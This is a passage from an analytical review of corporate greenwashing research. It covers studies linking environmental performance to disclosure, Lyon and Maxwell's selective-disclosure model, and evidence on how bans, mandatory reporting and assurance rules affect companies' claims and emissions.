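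Doan and Sassen (2020), in *The relationship between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, analysed 62 studies, nearly four times as many, with 56,387 observations. They found a weak negative association, meaning that poor performers disclose slightly more. They also found that the choice of measures does affect the results, as the Alder and Birch example would suggest. Their analysis deserves more weight because it is larger, so on quantity of disclosure alone, the evidence now slightly favours legitimacy theory.

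Tadros and Magnan (2019), in *How does environmental performance map into environmental disclosure?*, followed 78 companies for 14 years through their annual reports, regulatory filings and sustainability reports. They found little evidence that poor performers used disclosure to look legitimate. The sample is small, but because it covers the same companies over many years, one unusual year is less likely to skew the results than in most of the other studies.

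A strong relation that changes direction can also produce an average close to zero. In a 2011 study of 363 American companies, Dawkins and Fraas found that the best and worst environmental performers both disclosed more than those in the middle, according to Cho, Maurice and colleagues. Meng and colleagues found the same U-shape among 533 listed Chinese companies. The correlation between performance and disclosure was −0.25 among the poor performers and 0.48 among the good performers. In their meta-analysis, Cho, Maurice and colleagues averaged the two and entered the study as a single correlation of 0.115, which makes it look like weak support for voluntary disclosure theory. If the U-shape is common, each theory is right about a different group of companies. Lyon and Maxwell's economic model of selective disclosure also predicts a relation that changes direction as performance improves.

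The best evidence that pressure leads companies to disclose more comes from accidents. Patten compared other oil companies' annual reports from before and after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The companies disclosed more environmental information after the spill, and the increase was related to a company's size and to whether it owned part of Alyeska, the consortium that ran the Alaskan pipeline. The spill didn't change these companies' own pollution, so a change in their environmental records is unlikely to explain the increase. Deegan and colleagues found a similar response in Australia, where companies in the affected industries published more social information after five major incidents.

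The "brown firm with green talk" therefore exists, and is easiest to find after a scandal, but it is a poor general description of the companies that make environmental claims. Clean companies also make many claims, and the length of a company's report is almost useless as a guide to its emissions. A long report with few checkable figures is a better warning sign when compared with reports from competitors in the same industry. It is still only grounds for suspicion, because nearly all these studies count what companies disclose without asking whether it gives too good an impression. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou even found that more damaging firms disclose less selectively.

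## When does it pay a firm to disclose only its good news?

Hiding failures works only if outsiders don't notice what is missing or can't tell what its absence means. Companies plainly do withhold information, even though a well-known argument in economics implies that almost all of them would publish everything, because outsiders should assume the worst about whatever is left out. The reasons this argument fails help explain when greenwashing benefits a firm.

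### Why silence should look like bad news

Suppose every company has an environmental score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. Each company knows its score and can prove it for free, but cannot lie. If they all kept quiet, customers would guess the average, 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would gain by publishing. The silent companies would then have scores of 1, 2 or 3, and customers would guess 2. Companies with a 3 would then gain by publishing, which would lower the guess to 1.5, so companies with a 2 would gain by publishing too. Only companies with a 1 have nothing to gain, so customers can treat silence as proof of the worst score.

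Economists call this process unravelling. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces the idea to papers from 1978 to 1981 and tests it on 324 people in a laboratory. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and the other guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was closer. About 95 percent of players who saw a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those who saw a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 earned more than revealing it, because the guessers were not sceptical enough about silence.

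The players eventually behaved as the theory predicts when they switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Switching roles without this feedback did not have this effect, even when the experimenters later told players how often people revealed each number. Readers of a sustainability report seldom find out what the company left out, so they have little chance to learn the same scepticism.

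Even perfectly sceptical readers cannot assume the worst if the company may not have the information. A clothing company that says nothing about its suppliers' water pollution may be hiding terrible figures, or it may never have measured them. Some companies exploit this "benefit of doubt" by staying silent about what they do know (Duke University lecture slides, 2025). Disclosure costs have a similar effect, because a company with fairly good news may decide it isn't worth the expense of publishing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds that a company may keep quiet because it is unsure what its audience wants to hear.

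### Lyon and Maxwell's model

Lyon and Maxwell build their model of greenwashing on this doubt about what a firm knows. A firm has two activities, such as two factories. Each turns out well for the environment with probability *r* and badly otherwise, so a higher *r* means a greener firm. The manager has a probability *θ* (theta) of learning each outcome, and then decides what to publish to maximise the firm's market value. Investors know *r* and *θ*, but not the outcomes or which of them the manager has learned.

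If nobody punishes greenwashing, the manager publishes every known success and no failures. Investors expect this and lower their opinion of any activity that the firm leaves out. The chance that an unreported activity went well is

*q* = *r*(1 − *θ*) / (1 − *rθ*).

The top of the fraction is the chance that the activity succeeded without the manager finding out. The bottom is the chance that it goes unreported, which happens in every case except a known success. If *r* and *θ* are both 0.5, *q* is one third. Investors therefore think an unreported activity is less likely to have succeeded than an average one, but they do not assume it failed. As *θ* approaches 1, ignorance stops being a plausible reason for silence, *q* falls to zero, and unravelling works again.

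Lyon and Maxwell then add an activist who punishes hypocrisy rather than pollution. They had noticed that activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts against global warming, more than Exxon, which had spent years casting doubt on climate change. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign. In the model, the activist investigates a firm that reports one success and nothing about its other activity. If the activist finds that the firm knew of a failure, the activist penalizes it, for instance through a boycott.

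The strength of this threat is measured by *η* (eta), the expected penalty divided by the most a firm could gain by greenwashing, which is the difference in value between a success and a failure. If a firm has a 30 percent chance of being caught and would then lose twice that difference, its *η* is 0.6.

The only firm with a hard choice is one that knows of one success and one failure. A firm with only good news publishes it, and a firm with only bad news stays quiet, which the activist does not punish. Let a success be worth 1 and a failure 0, and suppose investors expect firms with mixed news to publish only the success. The firm can choose between

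- full disclosure, worth 1;
- selective disclosure, worth 1 + *q* − *η*;
- silence, worth 2*q*.

Selective disclosure is better for a firm than full disclosure if *q* is greater than *η*, and better than silence if 1 − *q* is greater than *η*. Greenwashing therefore pays firms with a moderate *q*. A very brown firm gains little by hiding a failure, because investors already assume that an activity it doesn't disclose has failed. A very green firm gains little by announcing a success, because investors already assume that its activities succeeded.

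### What happens when the penalty rises

The table compares two firms with mixed news, one with *r* = 0.5 and a greener one with *r* = 0.8. In both, the manager has an even chance of learning each outcome (*θ* = 0.5), so *q* is 0.33 for the browner firm and 0.67 for the greener one. The table gives the value of each choice under a weak and a stronger penalty, with the best choice in bold.

| Firm and penalty | Full disclosure | Selective disclosure | Silence |
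|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5, *η* = 0.25 | 1.00 | **1.08** | 0.67 |
| *r* = 0.8, *η* = 0.25 | 1.00 | **1.42** | 1.33 |
| *r* = 0.5, *η* = 0.6 | **1.00** | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| *r* = 0.8, *η* = 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.20 | **1.27** |

Under the weak penalty, both firms greenwash. Under the stronger one, the browner firm publishes everything and the greener firm says nothing.

The last two rows need a different calculation, because in equilibrium investors must be right about what firms do. Once investors expect firms with mixed news to stop greenwashing, they believe that a firm reporting a single success doesn't know its other outcome. They value that unknown outcome at *r* rather than *q*, so selective disclosure is worth 1 + *r* − *η*, which is 0.90 for the browner firm and 1.20 for the greener one. The silent group now includes firms with one success and one failure, which are worth 1 each, so the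 value of silence for the greener firm falls from 1.33 to 1.27, though silence is still its best choice.

Punishing greenwashing therefore always reduces it in this model, but it can also reduce what the public learns. A browner firm responds by disclosing its bad news too, while a greener firm responds by disclosing nothing, so the public loses a true piece of good news and still doesn't hear the bad news. Once *η* reaches 1, no firm greenwashes. Among firms with mixed news, the browner ones then disclose everything and the greener ones nothing, with the dividing line at *r* = 1/(2 − *θ*), or about 0.67 in this example. When *η* is between 0.5 and 1, some firms near the dividing line still greenwash part of the time.

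The same arithmetic helps to explain why studies disagree about whether polluters disclose more. With *θ* = 0.5 and *η* = 0.6, a firm with *r* = 0.6 publishes 0.72 outcomes on average across all the news it might have. A firm with *r* = 0.75 publishes 0.66, and one with *r* = 0.9 publishes 0.86. Greener firms have more good news to publish, but they are also more likely to publish nothing when their news is mixed. A study could therefore find that greener firms disclose more or that they disclose less, depending on which firms it sampled and how much pressure they faced.

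In this model, greenwashing hurts honest firms, even though investors are not fooled on average. When browner firms face the weak penalty, investors value those that report a single success at 1.33 each, before any penalty. One third of these firms are hiding a failure and are worth 1. The rest are honest firms that don't know their second outcome and are worth 1.5, so they each lose 0.17 because investors can't tell them from the greenwashers.

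Better internal information makes firms less likely to respond to a penalty with silence. If *θ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the greener firm facing the stronger penalty no longer goes silent. It publishes everything about 81 percent of the time and greenwashes the rest, because investors no longer believe that it might not know. Lyon and Maxwell use this result to argue that governments should encourage environmental management systems (procedures for tracking a company's environmental impact). Companies may need the encouragement because a manager with bad news is better off if investors think he might be ignorant. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study by Delmas that found many American companies avoided ISO 14001, a well-known standard for such systems, because they wanted to keep internal information from the public.

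### How far to trust the model

Lyon and Maxwell assume that firms cannot lie, so their model does not cover cases like Volkswagen's. They also assume that investors are fully rational. If real audiences are as trusting as the players in Jin and colleagues' experiment, hiding a failure is worth more to a firm than the model implies, and deterring it takes a bigger penalty.

The activist is the least realistic part of the model. Lyon and Maxwell give it a fixed rule rather than goals of its own, because they found no accepted theory of what activists want. A real group has limited staff and might stop checking once greenwashing became rare, which would make greenwashing attractive again. The activist in the model also never punishes silence. If activists campaigned against companies that refused to report, as some investors do, fewer green firms would stay silent.

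The model also assumes that the activist never accuses an innocent firm. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) drops this assumption, so even a well-run company may look bad after an investigation. It predicts that the companies most active on sustainability will disclose less, because more publicity would add little to their good reputations and could damage them. In data on 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022, sustainability reporting first rose with companies' internal efforts and then fell among the most active. This fits the prediction, although companies with many internal programmes might report less for other reasons.

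There is also some evidence that pressure makes brown firms disclose more. Lyon and Maxwell cite Reid and Toffel's finding that shareholder resolutions were more likely to prompt climate disclosure from companies in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and utilities, than from others. They also interpret oil companies' extra disclosure after the Exxon Valdez spill as a response to closer scrutiny of the whole industry.

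Finally, *r* is fixed, so a firm under attack can change what it says but not what it does. Real companies seem to change both. Altiorem's *The value of NGO activism* summarises a study of 1,212 allegations, made by activist groups between 2011 and 2022, that 287 listed companies had overstated their environmental or social record. After allegations about climate, companies reduced their direct (Scope 1) emissions, but often by shifting them to suppliers, which raises the companies' Scope 3 emissions.

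### Does scrutiny deter selective disclosure?

In the largest test of this idea, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou studied 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They expected dirty companies to avoid misleading disclosures because these companies would attract more attention from activists and journalists. The opposite was also plausible, because dirty companies have more to hide.

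Their measure compares the share of environmental indicators a company discloses with the share of its environmental damage those indicators cover. For example, a railroad company that produces 27 pollutants and publishes worldwide figures for 22 of them would look very open, because it has disclosed 81 percent of its indicators. But if those 22 pollutants cause only 51 percent of its environmental damage, its selective disclosure score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

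A positive score means a company disclosed its less harmful indicators, and a negative score means it disclosed the more harmful ones. Companies that publish everything or nothing score zero, since neither practice creates a misleading impression of openness. Unlike Yu and colleagues' score, the measure does not count full disclosure against a polluter.

The effect sizes below come from an earlier working paper by Marquis and Toffel, which used the same sample. The average score was −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The typical company was therefore not greenwashing by this measure. The table shows the estimated change in score, controlling for company size, profitability, industry and features of the country. The first four rows are for an increase of one standard deviation.

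| Characteristic | Change in selective disclosure score |
|---|---|
| Company's environmental damage | −0.101 |
| Country's exposure to global norms | −0.105 |
| Environmental groups per million people | +0.003 (not significant) |
| Civil liberties and political rights | +0.001 (not significant) |
| Company has a foreign stock listing | −0.027 |
| All sales abroad, compared with none | −0.019 (p = 0.06) |

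Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, with selective disclosure falling by almost half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of damage. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) conclude in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* that fear of scrutiny outweighs dirty companies' temptation to improve their reputations. The result resembles Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that dirtier firms respond to pressure by disclosing everything.

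Cleaner companies' higher scores do not prove that they greenwash. The average score is negative, so a higher score may only mean that a company puts less emphasis on its worst pollutants. Some clean companies might also have scored higher because they published nothing, which gave them a score of zero. When Marquis and Toffel left out all companies that published nothing, the results barely changed.

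The evidence about activists is weaker. Companies in countries with more environmental groups or stronger civil liberties did not disclose less selectively overall. The effect of each factor depended on how much environmental damage a company did. For a company one standard deviation dirtier than average, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of environmental groups was associated with a score about 0.014 lower. For a company one standard deviation cleaner than average, it was associated with a score about 0.018 higher. The equivalent figures for civil liberties are 0.009 lower and 0.015 higher. These differences are small compared with the score's standard deviation of 0.23.

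Marquis and Toffel found a much larger association with global norms, which they measured with an index of a country's trade, travel, internet access and political ties. They argue that executives in well-connected countries learn that people expect openness, and that executives of companies with foreign listings get used to stricter financial reporting. This estimate of the association may be fragile, because it was not statistically significant when they handled missing data another way, though that method did not account for the grouping of companies within countries.

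The national comparisons also rest on less information than the sample of 4,750 companies suggests, because more than half of the companies were American, British or Japanese and a country's institutions change little in four years. Countries with many environmental groups differ from others in more ways than the controls can cover. Marquis and Toffel inferred scrutiny from a company's environmental damage and home country, and did not observe whether activists were investigating the company.

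In *Does religiosity influence corporate greenwashing behavior?*, Gomes, Marsat and colleagues (2023) applied the same measure to 601 American companies from 2005 to 2019, which avoided differences between countries. Companies headquartered in more religious counties were less likely to disclose selectively, and Gomes and colleagues attribute this to greater risk aversion. If they are right, managers do see greenwashing as risky, and the same chance of being caught deters cautious managers more than bold ones.

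### Could the data supplier explain the result?

Marquis and Toffel got their figures for both damage and disclosure from one company, Trucost, which estimates the cost of businesses' environmental damage. Trucost divides a company's revenue among 464 industries and estimates its pollution from the typical amounts per dollar of revenue in each. It then multiplies the amount of each pollutant by a cost to society, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gases. The total is used both as the measure of how damaging the company is and as the denominator when Trucost calculates what share of the damage the company has disclosed.

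Errors in the total could therefore create a link between damage and disclosure. Suppose a company has two pollutants that each cause $1 million of damage, and it reports only one. It has disclosed half its indicators and half its damage, so its correct score is zero. If Trucost mistakenly doubles the damage from the reported pollutant, the company looks dirtier and its score falls to −0.17, the pattern Marquis and Toffel found. If Trucost doubles the damage from the unreported pollutant instead, the company looks equally dirty but its score rises to +0.17. The errors could exaggerate the finding or hide part of it, depending on which kind is more common.

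The measure could also produce the pattern without any errors. Suppose a cement maker and a glass maker each have 20 relevant indicators and publish only their greenhouse gas emissions. If those emissions cause 80 percent of the cement maker's damage, its score is 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75. If they cause 30 percent of the glass maker's damage, its score is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25. The two companies made the same choice, but the cement maker seems far more candid because one pollutant causes most of its damage. If most very damaging businesses have one dominant pollutant, they will get lower scores whether or not anybody scrutinises them. Marquis and Toffel controlled for industry, but only in broad groups, one of which contains stone, clay, glass and concrete.

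The results on activists and civil liberties are harder to explain by this distortion, because it would have to be greater in countries with more activists or more civil liberties. It could be, if companies in those countries are more likely to publish their greenhouse gas emissions at all. Activists would then have made companies more open, but not necessarily made dirty companies more candid than clean ones.

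Trucost's method also gives two steelmakers with the same revenue about the same damage estimate, even if one runs much cleaner furnaces. The study is therefore stronger evidence that companies in dirty industries disclose less selectively, and weaker evidence that companies that pollute more than others in their industry do. Marquis and Toffel varied the sample, the controls and the treatment of missing data in their robustness checks, but they kept Trucost's damage estimates. A more convincing test would use emissions that regulators had recorded at each company's plants, and would follow the same companies before and after activists began to investigate them.

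## Do weak rules allow greenwashing, and do stricter rules reduce it?

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an activist catches and punishes greenwashing. Governments can also punish it by law, and Delmas and Burbano argue that firms greenwash mainly because governments fail to do so. As evidence, they cite the US FTC, which listed 37 cases over environmental claims from 1990 to 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five.

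The law also covered only advertising for products and services, not a company's claims about its overall record. An advertiser that ignored an order to stop risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, and one that intended to defraud or mislead could also be criminally liable. It was also unclear what counted as a violation. In 2009 the FTC charged Kmart with falsely calling its disposable plates biodegradable. The plates might have decomposed in compost, but the FTC argued that such products usually end up in landfills, incinerators or recycling plants, where they cannot decompose in a reasonable time. The FTC conceded that even fruit and vegetables might fail this standard.

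Delmas and Burbano expect mandatory disclosure with independent audits to make greenwashing harder even if it stays legal, because anyone could then compare a firm's advertisements with its record.

The FTC's record shows that firms had little to fear, but it doesn't show that more enforcement would have changed what they said. A low case count is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that the regulator rarely prosecutes or that firms fear it enough to obey the law.

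Changes in the rules provide better evidence. Governments can ban misleading claims, require companies to publish environmental data, or require them to hire an outsider to check it. Most studies of these rules measure either emissions or claims, and few measure the gap between the two.

### Bans on misleading claims

Canada passed one of the strictest bans on greenwashing in June 2024. Companies can now be liable for environmental claims "not based on adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology" (quoted by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright). Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper, reported that the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, deleted everything on its website and social media feeds as soon as the law took effect.

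Others followed. In December 2025, an Environmental Finance headline, *Anti-greenwashing rule led 20% of oil and gas companies to cut ESG*, reported a regulator's finding about companies' ESG reports. In National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, Conor Chell, a lawyer at KPMG in Calgary, estimated that the "vast majority" of companies had removed their disclosures or revised them significantly. This is one lawyer's impression, and it may be too high because companies worried about their claims are more likely to consult a lawyer.

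The law clearly changed what some companies said, but it may not have deprived the public of useful information. Wren Montgomery, who co-wrote *The Means and End of Greenwash*, argued in the magazine Corporate Knights that many of the firms that removed claims had removed only those they could not verify, and so "had merely stopped greenwashing". Chell's clients might reply that a vague law also deters companies with good evidence from making claims. Settling this would require comparing the deleted claims with the companies' records, and comparing Canadian companies with similar ones elsewhere.

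The European Commission proposed a broader ban, the Green Claims Directive, in March 2023. Companies would have needed evidence and outside verification for claims to consumers such as "carbon neutral". *From Symbolic to Substantive Legitimacy* (Dutordoir, Struyfs and van Brenk, 2026) examined share prices on six dates in 2023 and 2024 when news made the directive more likely to pass. If investors thought it would hurt profits, prices should have fallen relative to the market on those dates. On average, the share prices of the 1,524 listed EU firms studied did not react significantly.

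Share prices reacted more favourably for firms with a record of greenwashing than for other firms. Dutordoir and colleagues suggest that a strict law would make these firms' future claims more believable. The reaction is some evidence against the idea that greenwashing is highly profitable, because investors who believed that should have valued these firms less. But share prices reflect what investors expected, and some may have doubted that the directive would become law. The study does not measure whether any firm changed its claims.

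### Does compulsory disclosure cut emissions?

There is much more evidence on compulsory disclosure, and most of it concerns emissions. Since 2013, the UK has required listed companies to publish their total Scope 1 and 2 greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares these companies with listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. It uses emissions from individual sites in the EU's carbon market, such as power plants and steel mills, and traces each site to its owner. Outside verifiers checked these figures before and after the law changed.

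Companies covered by the UK rule cut their emissions by about 8 percent compared with companies it did not cover. Their emissions per unit of sales also fell by about 10 percent, so they did not simply produce less. Their gross profit margins did not change significantly.

The reduction is surprising because the rule revealed little new information. Anybody could already look up each site's emissions in a public register, and more than two-thirds of the companies were also reporting voluntarily to CDP. The rule only saved readers from having to add up each company's sites. Downar and colleagues think that publishing one total in the annual report exposed companies to public shaming and pressure from customers, employees and investors.

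The study covers only direct emissions from sites in Europe, so it would miss any production that companies moved to other continents. A factory that shut its own generator and bought electricity instead would also count as having cut its emissions. The UK charged its power producers extra for emissions during the same years, which makes the reporting rule's effect harder to isolate.

*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found that emissions fell about 16 percent after the same law. It used figures that companies had volunteered to CDP and estimates from data providers. Its sample was also different, so the larger drop doesn't prove that companies exaggerated their cuts. The 8 percent estimate is more trustworthy, though, because outsiders had verified the emissions.

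*The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing* found that EU disclosure rules for investment funds had little effect on where investors put their money or on how sustainable the funds' holdings were. This was partly because the disclosures told investors little they could not already infer.

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers facilities rather than companies. Large industrial facilities, typically those that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, must report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Facilities began measuring in 2010, but the EPA published no data until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used this delay to separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. After publication, US facilities' emissions fell by 7.9 percent relative to those of facilities in Canada, where disclosure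 had been compulsory since 2004. Emissions did not fall significantly while US facilities were reporting only to the EPA, although Tomar had to estimate their emissions before 2010 to test this.

Managers seem to have used the data to compare their facilities with competitors'. Facilities that the data showed to be more carbon-intensive than their peers later made larger cuts. Cuts were also larger in states whose senators favoured climate action, which Tomar interprets as a sign that firms feared future laws. Punishment under the existing rule is unlikely to explain the cuts. Facilities certified their own reports, and the EPA had taken no enforcement action by the time of the study, although it could impose fines of up to $37,500 a day. Disclosure can therefore change behaviour with very little enforcement, at least when firms think stricter laws may follow.

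### Moving the pollution out of the report

A facility can improve its published figures without any benefit to the climate. Yang, Muller and Liang studied power plants under the same US programme. Plants that had to report cut their emission rates by 7 percent, but the researchers found no reduction across whole companies. Companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants had shifted emissions to the exempt ones. An NBER summary of an earlier version, *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), put the rise at some small exempt plants at 25 percent or more.

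Suppose a company has a reporting plant that emits 100,000 tonnes a year and an exempt plant that emits 16,000. If it moves enough generation to the exempt plant to shift 7,000 tonnes of emissions there, the published figure falls by 7 percent but total emissions stay at 116,000 tonnes. The company could then truthfully advertise a 7 percent cut at its reporting plant, so the rule would have given it a new opportunity for selective disclosure.

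Tomar found no evidence that facilities had merely cut output or moved it abroad, but companies could still have shifted it to exempt plants at home. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Under Pressure?*, also looked at whole companies and found that those covered by the programme improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) but did not reduce their absolute emissions.

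Evidence from China is similarly mixed. Chen and colleagues (2018), cited by Downar and colleagues, found that wastewater and sulphur dioxide pollution fell in cities with companies that had to publish social responsibility reports. But Jiang, Kang and Liang (2024), in *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure*, found that requiring companies to disclose their work on one problem can make another problem worse. During a national campaign against poverty, Chinese companies that had to disclose their contributions in their ESG reports gave more to poverty relief than companies that did not have to, but they also polluted more, especially if they were short of money or faced strong competition.

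The companies' reports would have shown real donations while their environmental record worsened. This is one of the clearest cases of a stricter rule making a company's record harder to judge from its report, although Jiang and colleagues measured donations and pollution rather than misleading claims.

### Does compulsory disclosure make claims more honest?

In *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues (2026) studied claims directly, by counting the misleading ESG communications that RepRisk had recorded. They followed 7,939 companies in 53 countries that introduced compulsory ESG disclosure at different times. Before the rules, a company had a 3.9 percent chance of being flagged for such a communication in a given year. Afterwards, the chance rose by about 1.1 percentage points, relative to companies not yet subject to such rules.

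On its face, this means that compulsory disclosure increased greenwashing. But RepRisk records only cases that somebody has noticed, and the rules also gave journalists and activists more data for checking claims. With invented numbers for the true rate of greenwashing, the same increase could have happened in several ways:

| | Companies that mislead | Share of these caught | Companies flagged |
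|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 13% | 30% | 3.9% |
| After, if more companies mislead | 16.7% | 30% | 5.0% |
| After, if detection improves | 13% | 38.5% | 5.0% |
| After, if detection improves and fewer mislead | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |

Akyildirim and colleagues think better detection is the more likely explanation for the increase. It was concentrated among large companies, companies followed by financial analysts, and companies in countries with free media and strong institutions, whereas they argue that companies hoping to exploit the new rules would do so where scrutiny was weak. The increase also appeared among companies that had published sustainability reports before they were required to, so it did not come only from companies new to reporting. Once disclosure was compulsory, share prices fell more after an accusation, particularly for more serious and widely reported incidents.

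Detection is the more plausible explanation, but these patterns do not rule out an increase in greenwashing. Large companies, for example, may have the most to gain from looking green. Flagged incidents also rose on topics the new rules did not cover, so the newly published data cannot explain the whole increase. Akyildirim and colleagues attribute the rise on those topics to closer scrutiny in general. Either way, the rules did not deter enough misleading claims to outweigh the extra detection.

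The prospect of a rule can lead companies to correct their figures. In March 2021, the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, asked the public for comments on climate disclosure and set up a task force to pursue misleading ESG claims. *Emissions Restatements after the SEC's Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures* (Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues, 2025) examined revisions of at least 5 percent to Scope 1 figures that companies had already given to CDP. After the SEC acted, the annual share of US public companies making such revisions rose from 2.6 percent to 12.2 percent. Compared with private companies, which also report to CDP but do not answer to the SEC, public companies became 6.1 percentage points more likely to revise a figure.

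Companies revised their reported emissions both up and down, so many of the original errors were probably honest mistakes. The median upward revision from 2011 to 2023 was large, at about 22 percent. Companies that revised upwards after the SEC's move later invested more in reducing emissions. This is good evidence that the threat of legal scrutiny makes checkable numbers more accurate, but not that it leads companies to tone down their slogans.

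Only one of these studies measured the gap itself. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Does mandatory greenhouse gas emissions reporting program deter corporate greenwashing?*, followed 2,731 listed US companies from 2007 to 2022 and found that greenwashing fell after the facility reporting programme began. They attribute the decline to better ESG performance and fewer inflated claims, and found that greenwashing fell most among large and profitable companies.

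The result supports Delmas and Burbano's prediction about compulsory data, but the measure of greenwashing may be a problem. Luu and colleagues used ESG disclosure and performance metrics. If the disclosure metric counts how much data a company publishes, as the one in Yu and colleagues' score does, a company could get a lower greenwashing score by publishing less rather than by becoming more honest. ESG is also much broader than the greenhouse gases the programme covers. Comparing companies' climate claims alone with their total emissions would be more convincing.

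Fiechter and colleagues, cited by Akyildirim and colleagues, found that companies strengthened their social responsibility efforts in response to EU reporting rules. Those efforts improve *P* in the greenwashing gap, but the finding doesn't show whether the companies' claims grew faster.

### Does outside assurance help?

Assurance means paying an accountant or another independent firm to check a sustainability report. *A Framework for Mitigating Greenwashing in Sustainability Reporting* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that assurance tends to reduce greenwashing, but that its effect depends on the strength of the law and the quality of the checks. Where standards are weak, a company can buy assurance to look credible without changing anything. Studies of assurance tend to cover single countries, and the review's main examples of success are from China.

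Aobdia and colleagues found that, after the SEC's move, companies with assured emissions data were less likely to revise their figures upwards but no less likely to revise them downwards. This suggests that assurance particularly limits understatement, which makes a company look better, since a general improvement in accuracy should have reduced both kinds of revision.

However, these companies chose to have their data checked, and careful companies may be more willing to pay for checks. Companies whose boards oversaw climate issues also made fewer upward revisions, so good management in general could explain part of the result. Other research on voluntary assurance has produced mixed results. Aobdia and colleagues cite one team that linked first-time assurance to lower emissions and another that found companies reported higher emissions after it. The higher figures could reflect more accurate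 reporting if the checks uncovered emissions that companies had missed. Hummel and Schlick found that weak performers disclosed more low-quality information whether or not their reports were assured.

None of these results shows what would happen if a law forced careless or dishonest companies to have their reports checked. The closest example is the EU's carbon market, which requires independent verifiers to check each site's emissions. But emissions are a narrow, measurable quantity, and a claim such as "committed to nature" is much harder to check.

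### The law in late 2026

The EU has tightened its rules on advertising while loosening those on reporting. From 27 September 2026, its directive on empowering consumers bans vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims that a product is carbon neutral because the company bought offsets. The Green Claims Directive would have gone further, but in June 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal, citing the administrative burden, and negotiations stalled. The law firm CMS notes that the stalled proposal does not affect the consumer directive.

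In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit compulsory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. These companies must also get "limited" assurance, in which a checker states only that it found nothing to suggest the report was wrong. The negotiators dropped a plan to move to a more demanding standard.

Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their global turnover for greenwashing without first going to court, according to Global Law Experts (2026).

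In Canada, private parties gained the right to bring greenwashing claims in June 2025. That November, the federal government announced changes to the law to "provide more certainty to the marketplace", according to the law firm Davies' *Governance Insights 2026*. Alberta has moved to protect companies from some lawsuits over climate disclosures. Politicians still invoke the federal law. BNN Bloomberg's *Competition Bureau should investigate government for 'greenwashing'* (2026) reported in August that an opposition leader wanted the regulator to investigate the government's own advertising for clean energy infrastructure.

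The United States still relies mainly on general laws against deception. The FTC polices advertising, and the SEC can pursue investment advisers for misleading ESG claims, as FTI Consulting's *When Sustainability Claims Become Evidence* explains. The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 but stopped defending it in court in 2025, and it has dissolved its climate task force.

The EPA proposed ending the facility reporting programme in September 2025 and estimated that this would save businesses $303 million a year (Segal, 2025, *U.S. EPA to Scrap Requirements to Report Greenhouse Gas Emissions*). The programme was still in force in May 2026 (PolicyRisk, 2026, *EPA Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*). If the EPA ends it, facilities will lose the figures they used to compare themselves with competitors, and outsiders will find it harder to check companies' climate claims.

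## When do firms exaggerate their environmental record, and when do they play it down?

Before the EPA made large facilities report their greenhouse gas emissions, American companies could choose to report them to a register run by the US Department of Energy. Congress provided for the register in 1992 so that companies could record their voluntary efforts and show what they had achieved. Lyon and Maxwell's example of utilities that reported cuts while their emissions rose comes from this register. A closer look at the same utilities shows that many reported smaller cuts than they had made.

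### A register with few rules

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) describe the original rules as "intentionally flexible to encourage the broadest possible participation". A company could report on single projects and choose which gases to include. It could measure a cut against its emissions in a past year or against a hypothetical level, and count emissions saved by its customers or carbon absorbed by trees. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 companies and other organisations had taken part.

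A utility could report the emissions it cut and leave out those it added without breaking any rule. If it closed an oil-fired unit, cutting emissions by 200,000 tonnes a year, and expanded a coal plant, adding 500,000, it could still report a reduction of 200,000 tonnes. In the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), the economist Thomas Lyon said that the companies were not lying but taking advantage of lax rules. Lyon and Eun-Hee Kim had compared 550 utility reports with the utilities' fuel records and found that emissions had risen in 323 cases. NRDC, an American environmental group, noted that 100 electric companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects by 1999, when the industry was emitting about 20 percent more carbon dioxide than in 1990.

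*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011), the finished study, reports the same contrast as Lyon and Maxwell, with emissions falling only among non-participants. Participants tended to be large utilities under strong pressure from regulators. Joining the register had no significant effect on how a utility's carbon intensity changed over time, so joining seems to have changed what utilities could say more than how they generated electricity.

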